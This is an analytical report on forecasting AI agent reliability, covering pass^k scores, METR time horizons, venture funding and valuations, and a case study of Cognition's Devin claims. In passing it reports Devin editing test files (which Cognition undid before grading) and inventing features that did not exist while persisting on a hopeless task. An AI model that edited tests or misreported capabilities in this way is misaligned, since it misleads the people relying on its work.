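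| Model | Average success | pass^3 | Share of success kept over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 61% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 45% | 79% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 51% | 36% | 70% |
| OpenCUA | 23% | 13% | 55% |

Here the more capable agents are also the steadier ones. This is compatible with Princeton's observation that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones, because an agent that fails a task every time is consistent but earns nothing for it on pass^3. If all tasks had been equally hard for Claude and its attempts independent, its pass^3 would have been only about 35%, so most of its successes must have been on tasks it could do dependably.

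Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also looked for the cause of the remaining variation. Removing randomness from models' word choice made two small models steadier but another less steady. Cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered Claude's pass^3 from 61% to 56%. Feedback helped much more. When a simulated user explained what had gone wrong and allowed up to five retries, pass^3 rose to 71% for Claude and from 36% to 63% for Kimi. The simulated user had information from the scoring program, so a real supervisor may not help as much. The result still suggests that assisted use can make up for a good deal of unreliability if the person checking can say what is wrong.

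### Work that people are paid to do

Agents have also improved greatly on real jobs. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave agents paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

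That is a remarkable increase in capability in about a year, but the failure rate is still nearly 60% by the standard a paying client would apply. The two lower scores show how much results depend on the model. A client who reviews the work before accepting it could already save a lot of money. The index doesn't measure whether an agent would succeed on the same project a second time.

OpenAI's own staff supply the research tasks that its agents work on. In March 2026, the agents completed without help an estimated 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October, the estimate was 46%. Some of the change may reflect which tasks staff chose to hand over. The true improvement was larger if staff gave the agents harder tasks as their trust grew, and smaller if they learned to avoid tasks that agents fail.

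Success rates on shorter tasks are less impressive. Naam compared the companies' internal data with an extrapolation of METR's trend, which gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, so their 80% horizons on real work are about 12 and 9 minutes. Drawing METR's curve through 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at about three hours gives OpenAI a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, with almost the same slope as the curve for Opus 4.6 on METR's tests. This rough calculation suggests that success falls with task length in much the same way on real work as on METR's tests, but from a far lower starting point.

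Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. The period is short, but the finding is a reason not to assume that agents improve as quickly outside tests as they do on them.

Human graders can also assess work that no program can score. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

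An agent can earn most of the marks on every task and still leave each one unfit to use without further work, so a manager who reads an average of 82% as "four tasks in five done" may be misled. The shortfall varied, and two Claude models did reach a contractor's level when analysing a data center. Epoch also found that models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. Like the discrimination scores, this suggests that an agent's assessment of its own work is a poor substitute for an independent check.

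METR's new tasks suggest a similar weakness in judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Epoch and METR tested research work, and most refund requests need much less judgment.

### How both trends can be true

"Reliability has barely moved" and "the 80% horizon keeps doubling" can both be true because they rest on different measurements. Princeton's overall score measures how steadily and predictably an agent behaves, and largely leaves out how many tasks it can do. A time horizon measures how long a task can be at a fixed success rate. An agent can therefore take on much longer tasks without becoming any more predictable at the limit of its ability.

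METR's curve makes this concrete. An agent's odds of failure, meaning its chance of failing divided by its chance of succeeding, are

(t/h)^β,

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. Suppose that β stays at 0.6, close to the value for Opus 4.6, while h rises from two hours to 12. The agent's success rate on a 20-minute task then goes from 75% to 90%. If its owner responds by giving it two-hour tasks instead, the success rate is back at 75%. The agent has become more reliable at the old job, and the owner, who now uses it for a harder one, sees as many failures as before.

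This also shows why doubling the time horizon doesn't halve the error rate. With β at 0.6, each doubling cuts the odds of failure on a given task by about a third. With β at 0.8, roughly the value for GPT-5, it cuts them by a little over 40%. The table uses METR's doubling times of 89 and 131 days to show how long it would take to go from 90% success on a fixed kind of task to higher rates.

| Target success rate | Doublings needed | Time needed |
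|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4 to 6 | 1 to 2 years |
| 99.9% | 8 to 11 | 2 to 4 years |

These figures are rough, because METR can measure the top of the curve least well and agents may improve more slowly at real work than on tests. The figures would be too pessimistic if companies began to train agents specifically to be dependable. Princeton's researchers think calibration and safety improved faster than consistency because companies worked on them deliberately.

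METR's data support forecasts that agents will handle longer software tasks, and that jobs at the edge of their ability today will later become fairly dependable. They do not show that an agent will be dependable on whatever task its owner gives it next. Princeton's data support a warning that a high average score does not guarantee that an agent will behave consistently or ask for help when it needs it. But the chance of repeated success has risen along with accuracy, so the data do not support the claim that customers get no more dependable results than they did in 2024.

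To meet the refund forecast, an agent needs a pass^5 of at least 95%. An agent's pass^5 can never exceed its average success rate, so the average has to reach 95% first. The most accurate agent in Princeton's study scored 80% in mid-2026 across customer service and GAIA tasks combined. If the odds of failure kept falling at the rates used above, the average would reach 95% between early and late 2027, and pass^5 would follow later. Refund requests may be easier than that mixture of tasks, and models newer than those Princeton tested are already on sale. But the forecast also requires real customer messages, checked answers and no wrong payment above $500, all of which make it harder to meet. An agent could meet the deadline at the end of 2027, but this evidence doesn't justify treating success as the default.

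## What funding rounds and valuations can reveal

No agent in the tests described so far meets the refund forecast, yet in November 2026 investors were willing to value Sierra at $30 billion. A forecaster has to work out how much confidence in the product this valuation implies.

### Why investors back products that will probably fail

A venture capital fund uses money from institutions such as pension funds and university endowments to buy shares in young private companies. It makes a profit if those shares have risen in value when another company buys the startup or the startup lists on a stock exchange. The fund's managers commonly take about 2% of the fund each year as a fee, plus about 20% of any profit. If a $100 million fund returns $300 million, their share of the profit is $40 million. If it returns nothing, they keep the fees and lose only the money they invested themselves, although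 they may struggle to raise another fund.

For the institutions, one large success can pay for many failures. Suppose a fund puts the same amount into many startups, and that a success returns 30 times the stake while a failure returns nothing. If the chance of success is p, the average return on each dollar is 30p. The fund breaks even when

30p = 1, so p ≈ 3.3%.

At a 10% chance of success, the fund triples its money on average, so a rational investor could back ten refund agents while expecting nine to fail.

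The chance an investor needs depends on how much the company could still grow.

| Return if the company succeeds | Chance needed to break even | Chance needed to triple the money |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times the stake | 1% | 3% |
| 30 times | 3.3% | 10% |
| 5 times | 20% | 60% |

For an investor who buys Sierra's shares at a $30 billion valuation to make 30 times their money, the company would have to reach $900 billion, or a higher valuation if it sells new shares along the way. If $150 billion is a more realistic success, the investor needs at least a 20% chance of reaching it to break even on average. A late round is therefore stronger evidence of investors' confidence in the business than an early one, though not necessarily of their confidence in the agent's reliability.

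Actual returns are about as lopsided as this arithmetic implies. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) cites Hall and Woodward's finding that about half of venture-backed startups ended up worth nothing to their investors and only 13% went public. It also cites Sahlman's finding that 10% of investments produce 85% of returns. If a fund with that distribution doubles its money overall, the best tenth of its investments return 17 times their cost, and the rest return a third of theirs on average.

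Even good investors find it hard to pick winners. Sequoia Capital put $12.5 million into Google in 1999 and sold the stake for 320 times as much in 2005. Bessemer Ventures, another well-known firm, turned down chances to invest in Google, Apple, Intel and eBay.

### What plentiful money does to prices

A simple model of a startup's price is

V = pW / m,

where W is what the company will be worth if it succeeds, p is the chance of that, and m is the average return investors insist on. Sierra's valuation almost doubled in six months. Investors may have come to think success twice as likely, or twice as valuable. They may also have settled for half the return, which would double the price even if they had learned nothing new about the agents.

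Investors pay higher prices when they have more money than good companies to spend it on. Gompers and Lerner (2000), in *Money chasing deals*, tested this by comparing the prices venture funds paid for new investments with the amount of money flowing into the funds. Prices rose when more money came in, even after they controlled for each company's characteristics and the level of the stock market. The result held when they compared changes in prices and inflows instead of their levels, which guards against mistaking a shared upward trend for a link between the two. The effect was greatest in the states with the most venture activity, where funds presumably compete hardest for the same startups.

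Gompers and Lerner found no apparent link between these changes in price and how well the companies eventually did. If investors had been paying more because they saw better prospects, the more expensive companies should have succeeded more often. But the finding is about how prices change over time, so it doesn't show whether investors in any given month pay more for the better of two refund agents.

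A forecaster should therefore compare a startup's valuation with those of similar companies that raised money at about the same time. An agent startup can look exceptional beside the whole market but ordinary beside other AI companies. PitchBook-NVCA (2026), a quarterly report by a data company and the US venture industry's trade association, gives median valuations for the first half of 2026. At the first large funding round, known as Series A, the median was $83 million for AI companies and $44 million for others. From the fourth such round onwards, it was $4.25 billion for AI companies and $644 million for others.

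### Startups from hot markets

A hot market is a period when investors fund unusually many startups. People often assume that hot markets produce worse companies because investors become careless. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf tested this by following 12,285 US startups that received their first early-stage funding between 1985 and 2004 through the end of 2010. They measured how hot the market was by counting the other startups that got their first funding in the same quarter.

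| | Active quarters | Quieter quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Startups per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Share that failed | 32% | 18% |
| Share that went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value on going public | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents per company that went public | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent | 8.4 | 5.5 |

The successful startups funded in active quarters were larger and, as far as patents can measure, more inventive than those funded in quieter ones, which investor carelessness alone would not explain. Multiplying the share of startups that went public by their average value gives about $38 million for every startup funded in an active quarter and $26 million for every startup funded in a quieter one. This somewhat overstates the advantage of active quarters, because their successful startups had also raised more money.

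The pattern held when Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf controlled for industry, location and other differences. Startups funded in a fairly hot quarter, busier than 75% of the others, had a 35% chance of failure, compared with 20% for those funded in a fairly cold quarter, busier than only 25%. Companies that went public were worth $54 million more if they had been funded in the hot quarter. The dot-com bubble accounts for much of the effect on failure. Without startups funded from 1998 to 2000, that effect shrank by more than half but remained significant, while the effect on the value of companies that went public hardly changed.

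The pattern has at least two possible explanations. A new technology may attract money and also be risky, in which case the money follows the opportunity. Or plentiful money may make investors bolder. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf separated these explanations with an instrumental variable, something that changes the amount of startup funding but should have no other connection to how the startups turn out. They chose the money raised by buyout funds, which buy established companies, largely with borrowed money.

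1. Pension funds and endowments tend to decide how much to put into private companies as a whole. When they put in more, both buyout funds and venture funds benefit.
2. Venture funds take one to three years to invest what they raise, so heavy buyout fundraising now predicts more startup funding later.
3. Money raised to buy an old manufacturer, say, should have nothing to do with how risky new technologies will be two years later.
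4. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf therefore used buyout fundraising from five to eight quarters earlier to predict how many startups got funding, and related the startups' outcomes to that predicted number alone.

Both effects were larger under this method than in the ordinary comparison, which suggests that money itself leads investors to back riskier and more original startups. The estimates depend on the third step, and will be wrong if a wave of optimism lifts buyout fundraising and still affects people's appetite for risk two years later. The results held when Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf controlled for the current level of buyout fundraising, which is some reassurance.

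Many investors made riskier choices in hot markets than they did in cold ones, so newcomers do not explain the whole pattern. Startups backed by less experienced investors failed about as often as those backed by experienced ones, but their successes were smaller and not clearly larger in hot markets than in cold ones. This gives a forecaster some reason to put more weight on a round led by an investor with a long record.

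By this measure 2026 is a hot market. PitchBook-NVCA estimates that 5,674 US startups raised their first venture round in the first half of the year, which puts 2026 on course for a record. The effect on a forecast about agents depends on whether it concerns typical products or the best one. A hot market should lower the estimated chance that a newly funded refund agent will still be on sale in three years, but slightly raise the chance that at least one company will build an exceptionally good agent, because more startups are trying unusual approaches. The refund forecast needs only one agent to pass, so it concerns the best product, though patent counts are very different from a test of reliability.

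### Why the headline valuation is usually too high

A headline valuation applies the price of the newest shares to every share, but new investors often get better terms than founders and employees. For example, they may be paid first if the company is sold cheaply.

Suppose a startup sells new shares amounting to 10% of the company for $100 million, and promises the buyers their money back before anyone else is paid. The headline valuation is $1 billion. Now suppose the company has an even chance of selling for $1.5 billion or for only $50 million. In the good case the new investors get 10%, or $150 million. In the bad case they take the whole $50 million. On average they get $100 million, so they paid a fair price. But the average value of the whole company is

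($1,500 million + $50 million) / 2 = $775 million,

and the headline figure is 29% too high. Nobody has lied or made a mistake.

Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, applied a more elaborate version of this reasoning to 135 US unicorns (private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion). They used the terms in the companies' legal filings to value each class of share separately. Reported valuations averaged 48% above the estimated fair value, and almost half the companies were worth less than $1 billion after the correction. Better terms for new investors can therefore raise a startup's reported valuation even when its prospects have not changed.

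The size of a round can also be misleading. According to PitchBook-NVCA, $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion round in May 2026 came from earlier commitments, so the new money was closer to $50 billion. Many large rounds are paid in instalments. Investors in the same round may pay different prices, and the headline valuation is usually based on the highest.

Valuations can also be years out of date. According to PitchBook-NVCA (2026), 41% of US unicorns at the end of 2025 had not raised money since at least 2022. Some of their shares trade privately. Dina (2026), in *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*, reports that shares in companies that last raised money in 2021 sell at a 59.1% discount. At that discount, a company once valued at $1 billion is worth about $410 million.

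Failing startups rarely announce a new valuation, so published valuations mostly come from successful ones. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) summarises an analysis by Nnamdi Iregbulem, which found that investors price new rounds at the seed stage, the earliest, at ten times the value of the median existing seed startup. Someone who follows news of agent startups' rising valuations will therefore see very little of the startups that are doing badly.

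### Where the money went from 2022 to 2026

The most complete yearly figures come from PitchBook-NVCA and cover only companies in the United States.

| Period | All venture funding | AI funding | AI share | AI deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $236.6 billion | $84.1 billion | 36% | 5,220 |
| 2023 | $166.2 billion | $70.6 billion | 42% | 4,965 |
| 2024 | $215.2 billion | $115.8 billion | 54% | 5,840 |
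| 2025 | $319.2 billion | $209.0 billion | 65% | 6,827 |
| First half of 2026 | $412.7 billion | $355.9 billion | 86% | 3,258 |

AI companies raised far more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but in slightly fewer deals per month. The growth came from the size of the largest rounds. US startups raised $267.2 billion in the first quarter, according to GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1* (2026). PitchBook-NVCA (2026) calculated that five companies raised $195.6 billion of this, or 73%. OpenAI's round alone was $122 billion, according to GamesBeat's *1st half of 2026 breaks VC records* (2026).

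That round and Anthropic's $65 billion in May total $187 billion, more than half of all AI funding in the half-year. The other AI companies still raised about $169 billion, so funding also rose outside those two rounds. But a few decisions about two companies account for most of the total, so a forecaster would be badly wrong to read it as the combined judgment of thousands of investors.

Dominguez puts total US funding for the first nine months of 2026 at $515.8 billion, with 82.7% going to AI. Subtracting the half-year figures leaves about $103 billion for the third quarter, including about $71 billion for AI. US funding for AI companies fell to well under half its average for the previous two quarters. Agents did not get worse over the summer; funding fell mainly because no company closed a round on the scale of OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

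The longer record gives even more reason to be careful with funding totals. OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, which uses data from Preqin, a company that tracks private investment, reports that AI firms worldwide raised $257.3 billion in 2021, $123.6 billion in 2023 and $258.7 billion in 2025. Funding fell by about half between 2021 and 2023 while models kept improving. The 2025 total was almost the same as the 2021 total, even though the time horizons of the best models grew from minutes to hours between 2023 and 2025 alone.

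This is partly because the money went to different things. Companies working on transport and self-driving vehicles attracted the most AI investment from 2012 to 2022. By 2025 the leading category was computing infrastructure, with $109.3 billion, or 42% of the total. The OECD counts AI model developers such as Anthropic and Mistral in that category. PitchBook-NVCA notes that low interest rates also raised prices for almost every kind of startup in 2021. Total AI funding has been a poor guide to what AI could do at the time.

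Venture funding totals differ between datasets. The OECD puts the worldwide total for 2025 at $427.1 billion, while SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026) reports a PitchBook figure of $512 billion, 20% more. The totals for American AI companies are closer, at $194 billion from the OECD and $209 billion from PitchBook-NVCA. To measure growth, a forecaster should take both years from the same dataset. Summaries can also introduce errors. Huxiu's *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元，美国风投资金转向AI算力与国防产能* (2026) correctly gives $679 billion as Crunchbase's worldwide total, but a summary at the top of the same page presents it as the US total.

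### Why nobody agrees on funding for agents

Funding totals for "agentic AI" are much less settled than totals for AI as a whole, because people disagree about which companies sell agents. *Agentic AI Startup Funding 2025-2026*, from the market research seller New Market Pitch, uses a narrow definition. It counts publicly announced share sales of at least $300,000 by companies that devote more than 80% of their activity to software that plans and carries out multi-step tasks. It excludes assistants that only help a person, and broad AI companies for which agents are only one product. It found 59 deals worth $4.738 billion from July 2025 to June 2026.

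OpenAI and Anthropic also sell agents, and both closed very large funding rounds in the same twelve months. Counting them would make the funding total much larger.

| Companies counted | Total, July 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| New Market Pitch's list | $4.7 billion |
| The list plus OpenAI's $122 billion round | $127 billion |
| The list plus the OpenAI round and Anthropic's $65 billion round | $192 billion |

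The largest figure is forty times the smallest, and neither is exactly wrong. The smallest leaves out the companies whose models make most agents possible, while the largest includes a great deal of money for chatbots, research and computing that has no direct connection to agents. If a headline reports "agent funding" without a list of companies, the figure could be based on either definition or one in between.

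New Market Pitch publishes its list, so readers can check it. Decagon is missing, although its January 2026 deal falls within those twelve months. Three rounds, one by the coding startup Cognition and two by Sierra, make up 48.5% of the total. Without the rounds above $50 million, the total falls to $1.038 billion. Sierra's $1.75 billion round in November 2026 equals 37% of the previous year's total, so growth in this market depends heavily on when one or two companies raise money.

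The median deal on the list was $30 million, and more than two thirds of the deals were at the two earliest stages. By the arithmetic above, investors can accept the lowest chance of success at those stages. The number of agent startups is therefore poor evidence that agents work, though it is good evidence that many people want to build them.

### Whether money causes progress

One objection is that what investors know hardly matters, because their money can make agents better regardless. It pays for computing power, experiments and staff, so a funding boom today might lead to more reliable agents later.

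There is good evidence that venture money causes innovation in general. *Short-Term America Revisited* (Gompers and Lerner, 2003) describes a study by Kortum and Lerner that used a 1979 change in US pension rules, which greatly increased venture funding for reasons unrelated to new technology. Kortum and Lerner found that a dollar of venture capital was three to four times as effective at producing patents as a dollar of ordinary corporate research.

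Booms weaken the effect only slightly. Using data on twenty manufacturing industries from 1965 to 1992, Gompers and Lerner found that venture money was about 15% less effective in the most heavily funded 1% of cases. If funding triples and each dollar is 15% less effective, the total effect is still about two and a half times as large. But the data end before the dot-com boom, when nine internet pet food suppliers competed with one another. Agent startups may be repeating this pattern, since Sierra, Decagon, Fin and Parloa all sell customer service agents to large companies. Duplicated effort produces fewer new ideas per dollar, although buyers may gain from the competition.

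Funding for a refund startup probably affects its agent's reliability less than funding for the company whose model it uses. PitchBook-NVCA notes that startups can build on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, without training their own. When OpenAI or Anthropic releases a better model, a startup that rents its models can switch to the new one and may handle more requests correctly without raising more money. The startup still has to test the new model on its own cases because, as the Princeton results showed, a more accurate model can be just as erratic as the one before it.

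Venture totals also exclude a lot of the relevant spending. The OECD warns that its figures leave out what public companies and governments invest internally, and Google pays for much of its AI research from its own profits. That may help explain how models improved so much while venture funding was falling.

Money does help, but a forecaster can easily count its effect twice. METR's time horizons grew quickly during years in which AI funding also grew quickly, so anyone who extends that trend is already assuming that spending will keep rising. Another record round mostly confirms that assumption and should change the forecast very little. A collapse in funding for model developers would be more informative, because it would remove something the trend depends on.

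Even if extra funding does speed up progress, the effect on reliability might be modest. Suppose an agent currently fails on 10% of refund requests, and the extra money brings progress forward by one doubling of the time horizon. With the slope used earlier for Claude Opus 4.6, the odds of failure fall by about a third, which lowers the failure rate to roughly 7%. That would help a shop with a million requests a year, but the agent would still need supervision.

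How long the improvement takes depends on what the money buys. A developer that rents existing computers can start new experiments within weeks, while one that has to build a data center may wait a year or two. Training and testing a model then takes several months, and a startup has to adopt it before an independent tester can measure the result. A reasonable guess is nine months to three years from the announcement of a round to a published score. Money that is still in a venture fund takes longer, because the fund may need up to three years to invest it.

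The refund forecast expires at the end of 2027, so the giant rounds of early 2026 have time to affect the outcome. Sierra's November round leaves thirteen months, which is enough to hire people and fix known faults but probably too little for any new data center to make a difference. A round announced in the autumn of 2027 would come too late to improve the agents being tested, and would help the forecaster only as a hint about results that investors had already seen.

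## Checking a startup's claim, with Devin as the example

Funding announcements usually include claims about what the product can do. These claims are often easier to check than the valuation, because a claim about an agent has to be based on a set of attempts, even if the company describes only one of them. Seven questions help establish what those attempts were. Devin, a coding agent made by the startup Cognition, is a good example to use because outsiders have tested it repeatedly since its launch in March 2024.

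### Seven questions

| Question | What to assume if the company gives no answer |
|---|---|
| Which tasks did the agent try? | The claim covers only the tasks shown and close variations on them |
| How many did it try? | It can do such a task at least once, and its success rate is unknown |
| Who chose the tasks? | The company chose tasks that suit the agent |
| How often did it run each task? | A score is an average or a best attempt, and pass^k is lower |
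| How much did people help? | Someone was ready to rescue it, so the result applies to assisted use |
| Who graded the work? | The company did, and it passed the doubtful cases |
| Has an outsider repeated the result? | No, so the result is provisional |

Unlike the revised refund forecast, which already settles most of these points, launch videos usually settle none of them. An agent that succeeds on one attempt in ten has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts, so an employee who keeps trying can film a flawless, genuine demonstration of a product that usually fails.

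When a company doesn't give an answer, a forecaster should consider a wider range of success rates plausible, and usually lower the middle of that range. A company with a good answer has a reason to publish it, so silence is some evidence of a bad one. How strong that evidence is depends on how common it is to publish. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new agent has an even chance of being dependable, and that 60% of companies with dependable agents publish their number of attempts, as do 20% of the rest. Silence then lowers the chance to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or 33%. If only 30% of companies with dependable agents publish the number, and the 20% stays the same, silence lowers the chance to 47%.

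Launch posts are of the second kind, since most leave out nearly everything in the table. A forecaster should also count those omissions as one piece of evidence instead of seven, because they share a cause. A gap in an otherwise thorough technical report is more suspicious.

### What Cognition claimed in 2024

In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Wu (2024), Cognition's chief executive, presented Devin as a teammate that could work alongside a programmer or complete tasks alone for the programmer to review. Wu gave examples of Devin building a website, fixing bugs and doing a paid job from the freelance marketplace Upwork. The post doesn't give the number of jobs Devin attempted.

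It does give a benchmark score. Devin resolved 13.86% of a sample of issues from SWE-bench, a test built from real bug reports and feature requests in open-source software. Three days later, Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) answered most of the seven questions:

- Cognition drew 570 of the benchmark's 2,294 issues at random, and Devin resolved 79.
- Devin saw only the description of the issue and the code as it stood at the time. It had 45 minutes and no human help.
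- Programs graded the work by running tests, after Cognition had undone any changes Devin had made to the test files.
- Cognition inspected the successful runs for copied answers and published all of Devin's edits so that outsiders could check them.

The report has no figures for repeated runs. With 570 issues, chance alone could move the score only to between about 11% and 17%.

The comparison with earlier systems is less reliable. Wu compared the 13.86% with a previous best of 1.96%, or 4.80% for systems that had been told which files to edit. Devin could run its code, see an error and try again, and Cognition acknowledges that neither comparison is strictly fair. Some issues were also impossible to resolve as posed. One required an error message whose exact wording Devin had no way of knowing. Devin resolved 23 of 100 issues when Cognition showed it the tests in advance.

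Cognition's data was good evidence that Devin could resolve about one issue in seven without help, which was impressive in March 2024, but also that nobody should leave it unattended. Anyone who took "the first AI software engineer" to mean a replacement for a human engineer was going well beyond that data.

Six months later, Cognition's *A review of OpenAI’s o1 and how we evaluate coding agents* (2024) reported a much higher score for Devin, 74.2% on a benchmark of realistic programming jobs. Cognition wrote the tasks, trained Devin on others from the same collection, and used AI agents to grade many of the results. Each attempt received a score between 0 and 1, so the 74.2% is an average score rather than the share of jobs Devin finished. Outsiders couldn't repeat the test because the tasks were private.

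### Answer.AI's twenty tasks

Three researchers at Answer.AI, an AI lab, found few detailed accounts of people using Devin, so they spent a month giving it their own work. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) lists 20 tasks, of which 3 succeeded, 14 failed and 3 were inconclusive.

If the 20 tasks were a random sample of the work people might give Devin, the usual 95% range for its true success rate p contains every value for which

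|0.15 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 20).

The right-hand side is the largest gap that chance would normally produce between the true rate and the observed 15%. True rates from about 5% to 36% fall within that gap. The result also depends on the scoring, partly because one of the three successes was a research task whose sample code was not fully correct.

| Scoring | Successes | Range for the true rate |
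|---|---|---|
| Only clear successes count | 3 of 20 | 5% to 36% |
| Inconclusive results left out | 3 of 17 | 6% to 41% |
| Inconclusive results count as successes | 6 of 20 | 15% to 52% |
| The success with faulty code counts as a failure | 2 of 20 | 3% to 30% |

None of these ranges comes close to 74%. All but the third contain 13.86%, and the third only just misses it. The test that damaged Devin's reputation therefore produced almost the same success rate as the benchmark result Cognition had advertised ten months earlier, although the tasks were different and Devin had changed.

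The 20 tasks were not really a random sample. Devin succeeded on the first two, which got the testers excited about it, and on only one of the other 18. If the three successes had fallen at random among the 20 tasks, the chance of the first two both succeeding would have been (3/20) × (2/19), or 1.6%, so the testers probably started with easier jobs. Devin also succeeded on none of the nine tasks that involved analysing or changing existing code, and several of those relied on programming tools central at Answer.AI but less common elsewhere. A company with more conventional software might have had better results.

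The time lost to failures may matter more than their number. Husain and colleagues could find no pattern that predicted which tasks would work. They asked Devin to set up several applications in a way that the hosting service did not support, and it spent more than a day trying, inventing features that did not exist. One tester worked with Devin for several hours on a feature, gave up, and wrote it in about 90 minutes. Devin would have been much more useful, even at the same success rate, if it had recognised hopeless tasks and stopped.

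*Hands-on Experience with Devin* (2025), by a Stanford researcher who used Devin for a month with a student, describes similar problems and sorts them into categories such as poor communication and poor planning. It only partly confirms the first test, because it gives no success rate and the researcher wrote it in response to Answer.AI's post. The researcher still considered Devin a solid step forward.

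Rerunning the 20 tasks on the current version of Devin would be an inexpensive way to measure its progress. Twelve successes would be enough to show a clear improvement, because the range for 12 out of 20 starts at 39%, above the top of the original range.

### Merged code

Cognition's later claims rely heavily on pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that someone either merges into the main version or closes. According to Cognition's *Devin's 2025 Performance Review*, customers merged 67% of Devin's pull requests, up from 34% a year earlier. The review doesn't give the number of pull requests or describe how the mix of tasks changed.

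Outsiders can check the trend on public code. Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, studied 2,252 pull requests that Devin opened between December 2024 and July 2025. Programmers accepted 61.6% of them. Devin was the only one of five agents whose acceptance rate rose steadily, from about 60% to 80% on the fitted trend. It rose even though a growing share of Devin's pull requests were for new features, which are harder to get accepted than documentation.

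The gain is smaller if every pull request counts equally. In the final 11 weeks, when all five agents were active, the acceptance rates were as follows.

| Agent | Accepted, May to July 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 79.9% |
| Cursor | 74.4% |
| Claude Code | 72.6% |
| Devin | 68.0% |
| GitHub Copilot | 68.0% |

Devin was especially weak at fixing bugs. Over the whole period, programmers accepted 45.6% of its fixes, compared with 83.0% for Codex. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that Devin's merge rate rose over time, but that the odds of a merge were about seven times as high for Claude's pull requests as for Devin's. These comparisons may partly reflect who uses each agent and for what, but they don't support the idea that Devin was ahead of its rivals.

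More recent figures come from Amplifying, a site that tracks AI tools on GitHub, where programmers share code. Its *Devin* reports that people merged 70.4% of the 83,590 pull requests Devin opened in eight weeks from late August 2026. For the previous eight weeks, Amplifying had reported 60.3% of 63,599. Part of this rise may have come from a change in users rather than very fast progress by Devin, because the number of people behind the most recent 12,600 or so pull requests in each report fell from 1,756 to 1,220. The 70.4% is also hard to compare with Pinna and colleagues' 61.6% for 2025, which covers only closed pull requests on which someone other than their creator had commented.

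A merge can mean that a careful engineer read and approved the code, or that the person who asked for it clicked a button. In Amplifying's samples, half of Devin's merges happened within 23 minutes, and another person reviewed only 18.3% of the merged pull requests. That share was 51.6% for code owned by companies or with at least a modest following. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 39.7% of pull requests from five agents, including Devin, received a review or comment from an account other than the author's. Merge rates also don't count bugs found later or repairs people make before merging.

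Some of Cognition's figures leave out failures. Cognition reports in *More Devins in More Places* (2026) that Devin commits 89% of the code its engineers produce. This shows how heavily they use Devin, but code kept after three discarded attempts adds as much to the 89% as code kept on the first. Similarly, Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* counts a work session that produced pull requests as productive if someone merged any of them. Like pass@k, that is a fair measure when an engineer can easily tell which attempt is good.

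The 2025 review is more informative about Devin's limits. Cognition recommends Devin for jobs with clear requirements and checkable results that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. It acknowledges that Devin can't complete an ambiguous project using only its own judgment, and that it usually does worse when instructions change partway through. People still have to check the logic of Devin's tests and its reviews of other code. A company has little reason to invent such weaknesses, so a forecaster can give these statements more weight than the success stories around them.

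### Repeated attempts in 2026

Merge rates cannot show whether Devin would succeed twice at the same job, but a test from November 2026 can. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala et al., 2026) put agents through simulated workdays in 60 occupations, with AI models playing their coworkers. Most of the work was technically easy, and the hard part was knowing what to share, what to promise and whose approval to get. Devin attempted each of the 100 tasks three times with each of three combinations of models, including SWE-2, a coding model Cognition developed itself.

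| Agent | Success on a single run | At least one success in three | Three successes in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devin with Claude Opus 5.5 | 35.0% | 63.6% | 11.1% |
| Devin with Claude Opus 5.5, helped by SWE-2 | 33.8% | 56.1% | 15.3% |
| Devin with SWE-2 | 10.7% | 20.4% | 4.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, the best agent in the study | 68.2% | 84.0% | 50.0% |

On more than half the tasks, Devin with Opus 5.5 succeeded on some runs and failed on others. An employer who had seen it complete one of those tasks would have had little idea whether it would succeed the next time.

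Several features of the test make Devin's score hard to interpret. Cognition sells Devin mainly for programming, but the test used office work. Barres and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of four models, including Opus 5.5, had failed, which probably lowered Devin's score. But the AI grader tended to be more lenient than human reviewers when they disagreed.

Office work is still relevant because Cognition (2026) wrote in its December 2026 funding announcement that agents can now work "as a team of coworkers" instead of as assistants. It also quoted an engineer at Mercor, where Barres works, who put the productivity gain from Devin at 10 to 15 times or more. The engineer and the researchers could both be right, because an engineer can throw away bad code before anyone uses it, while an agent in the simulated office had already sent its emails.

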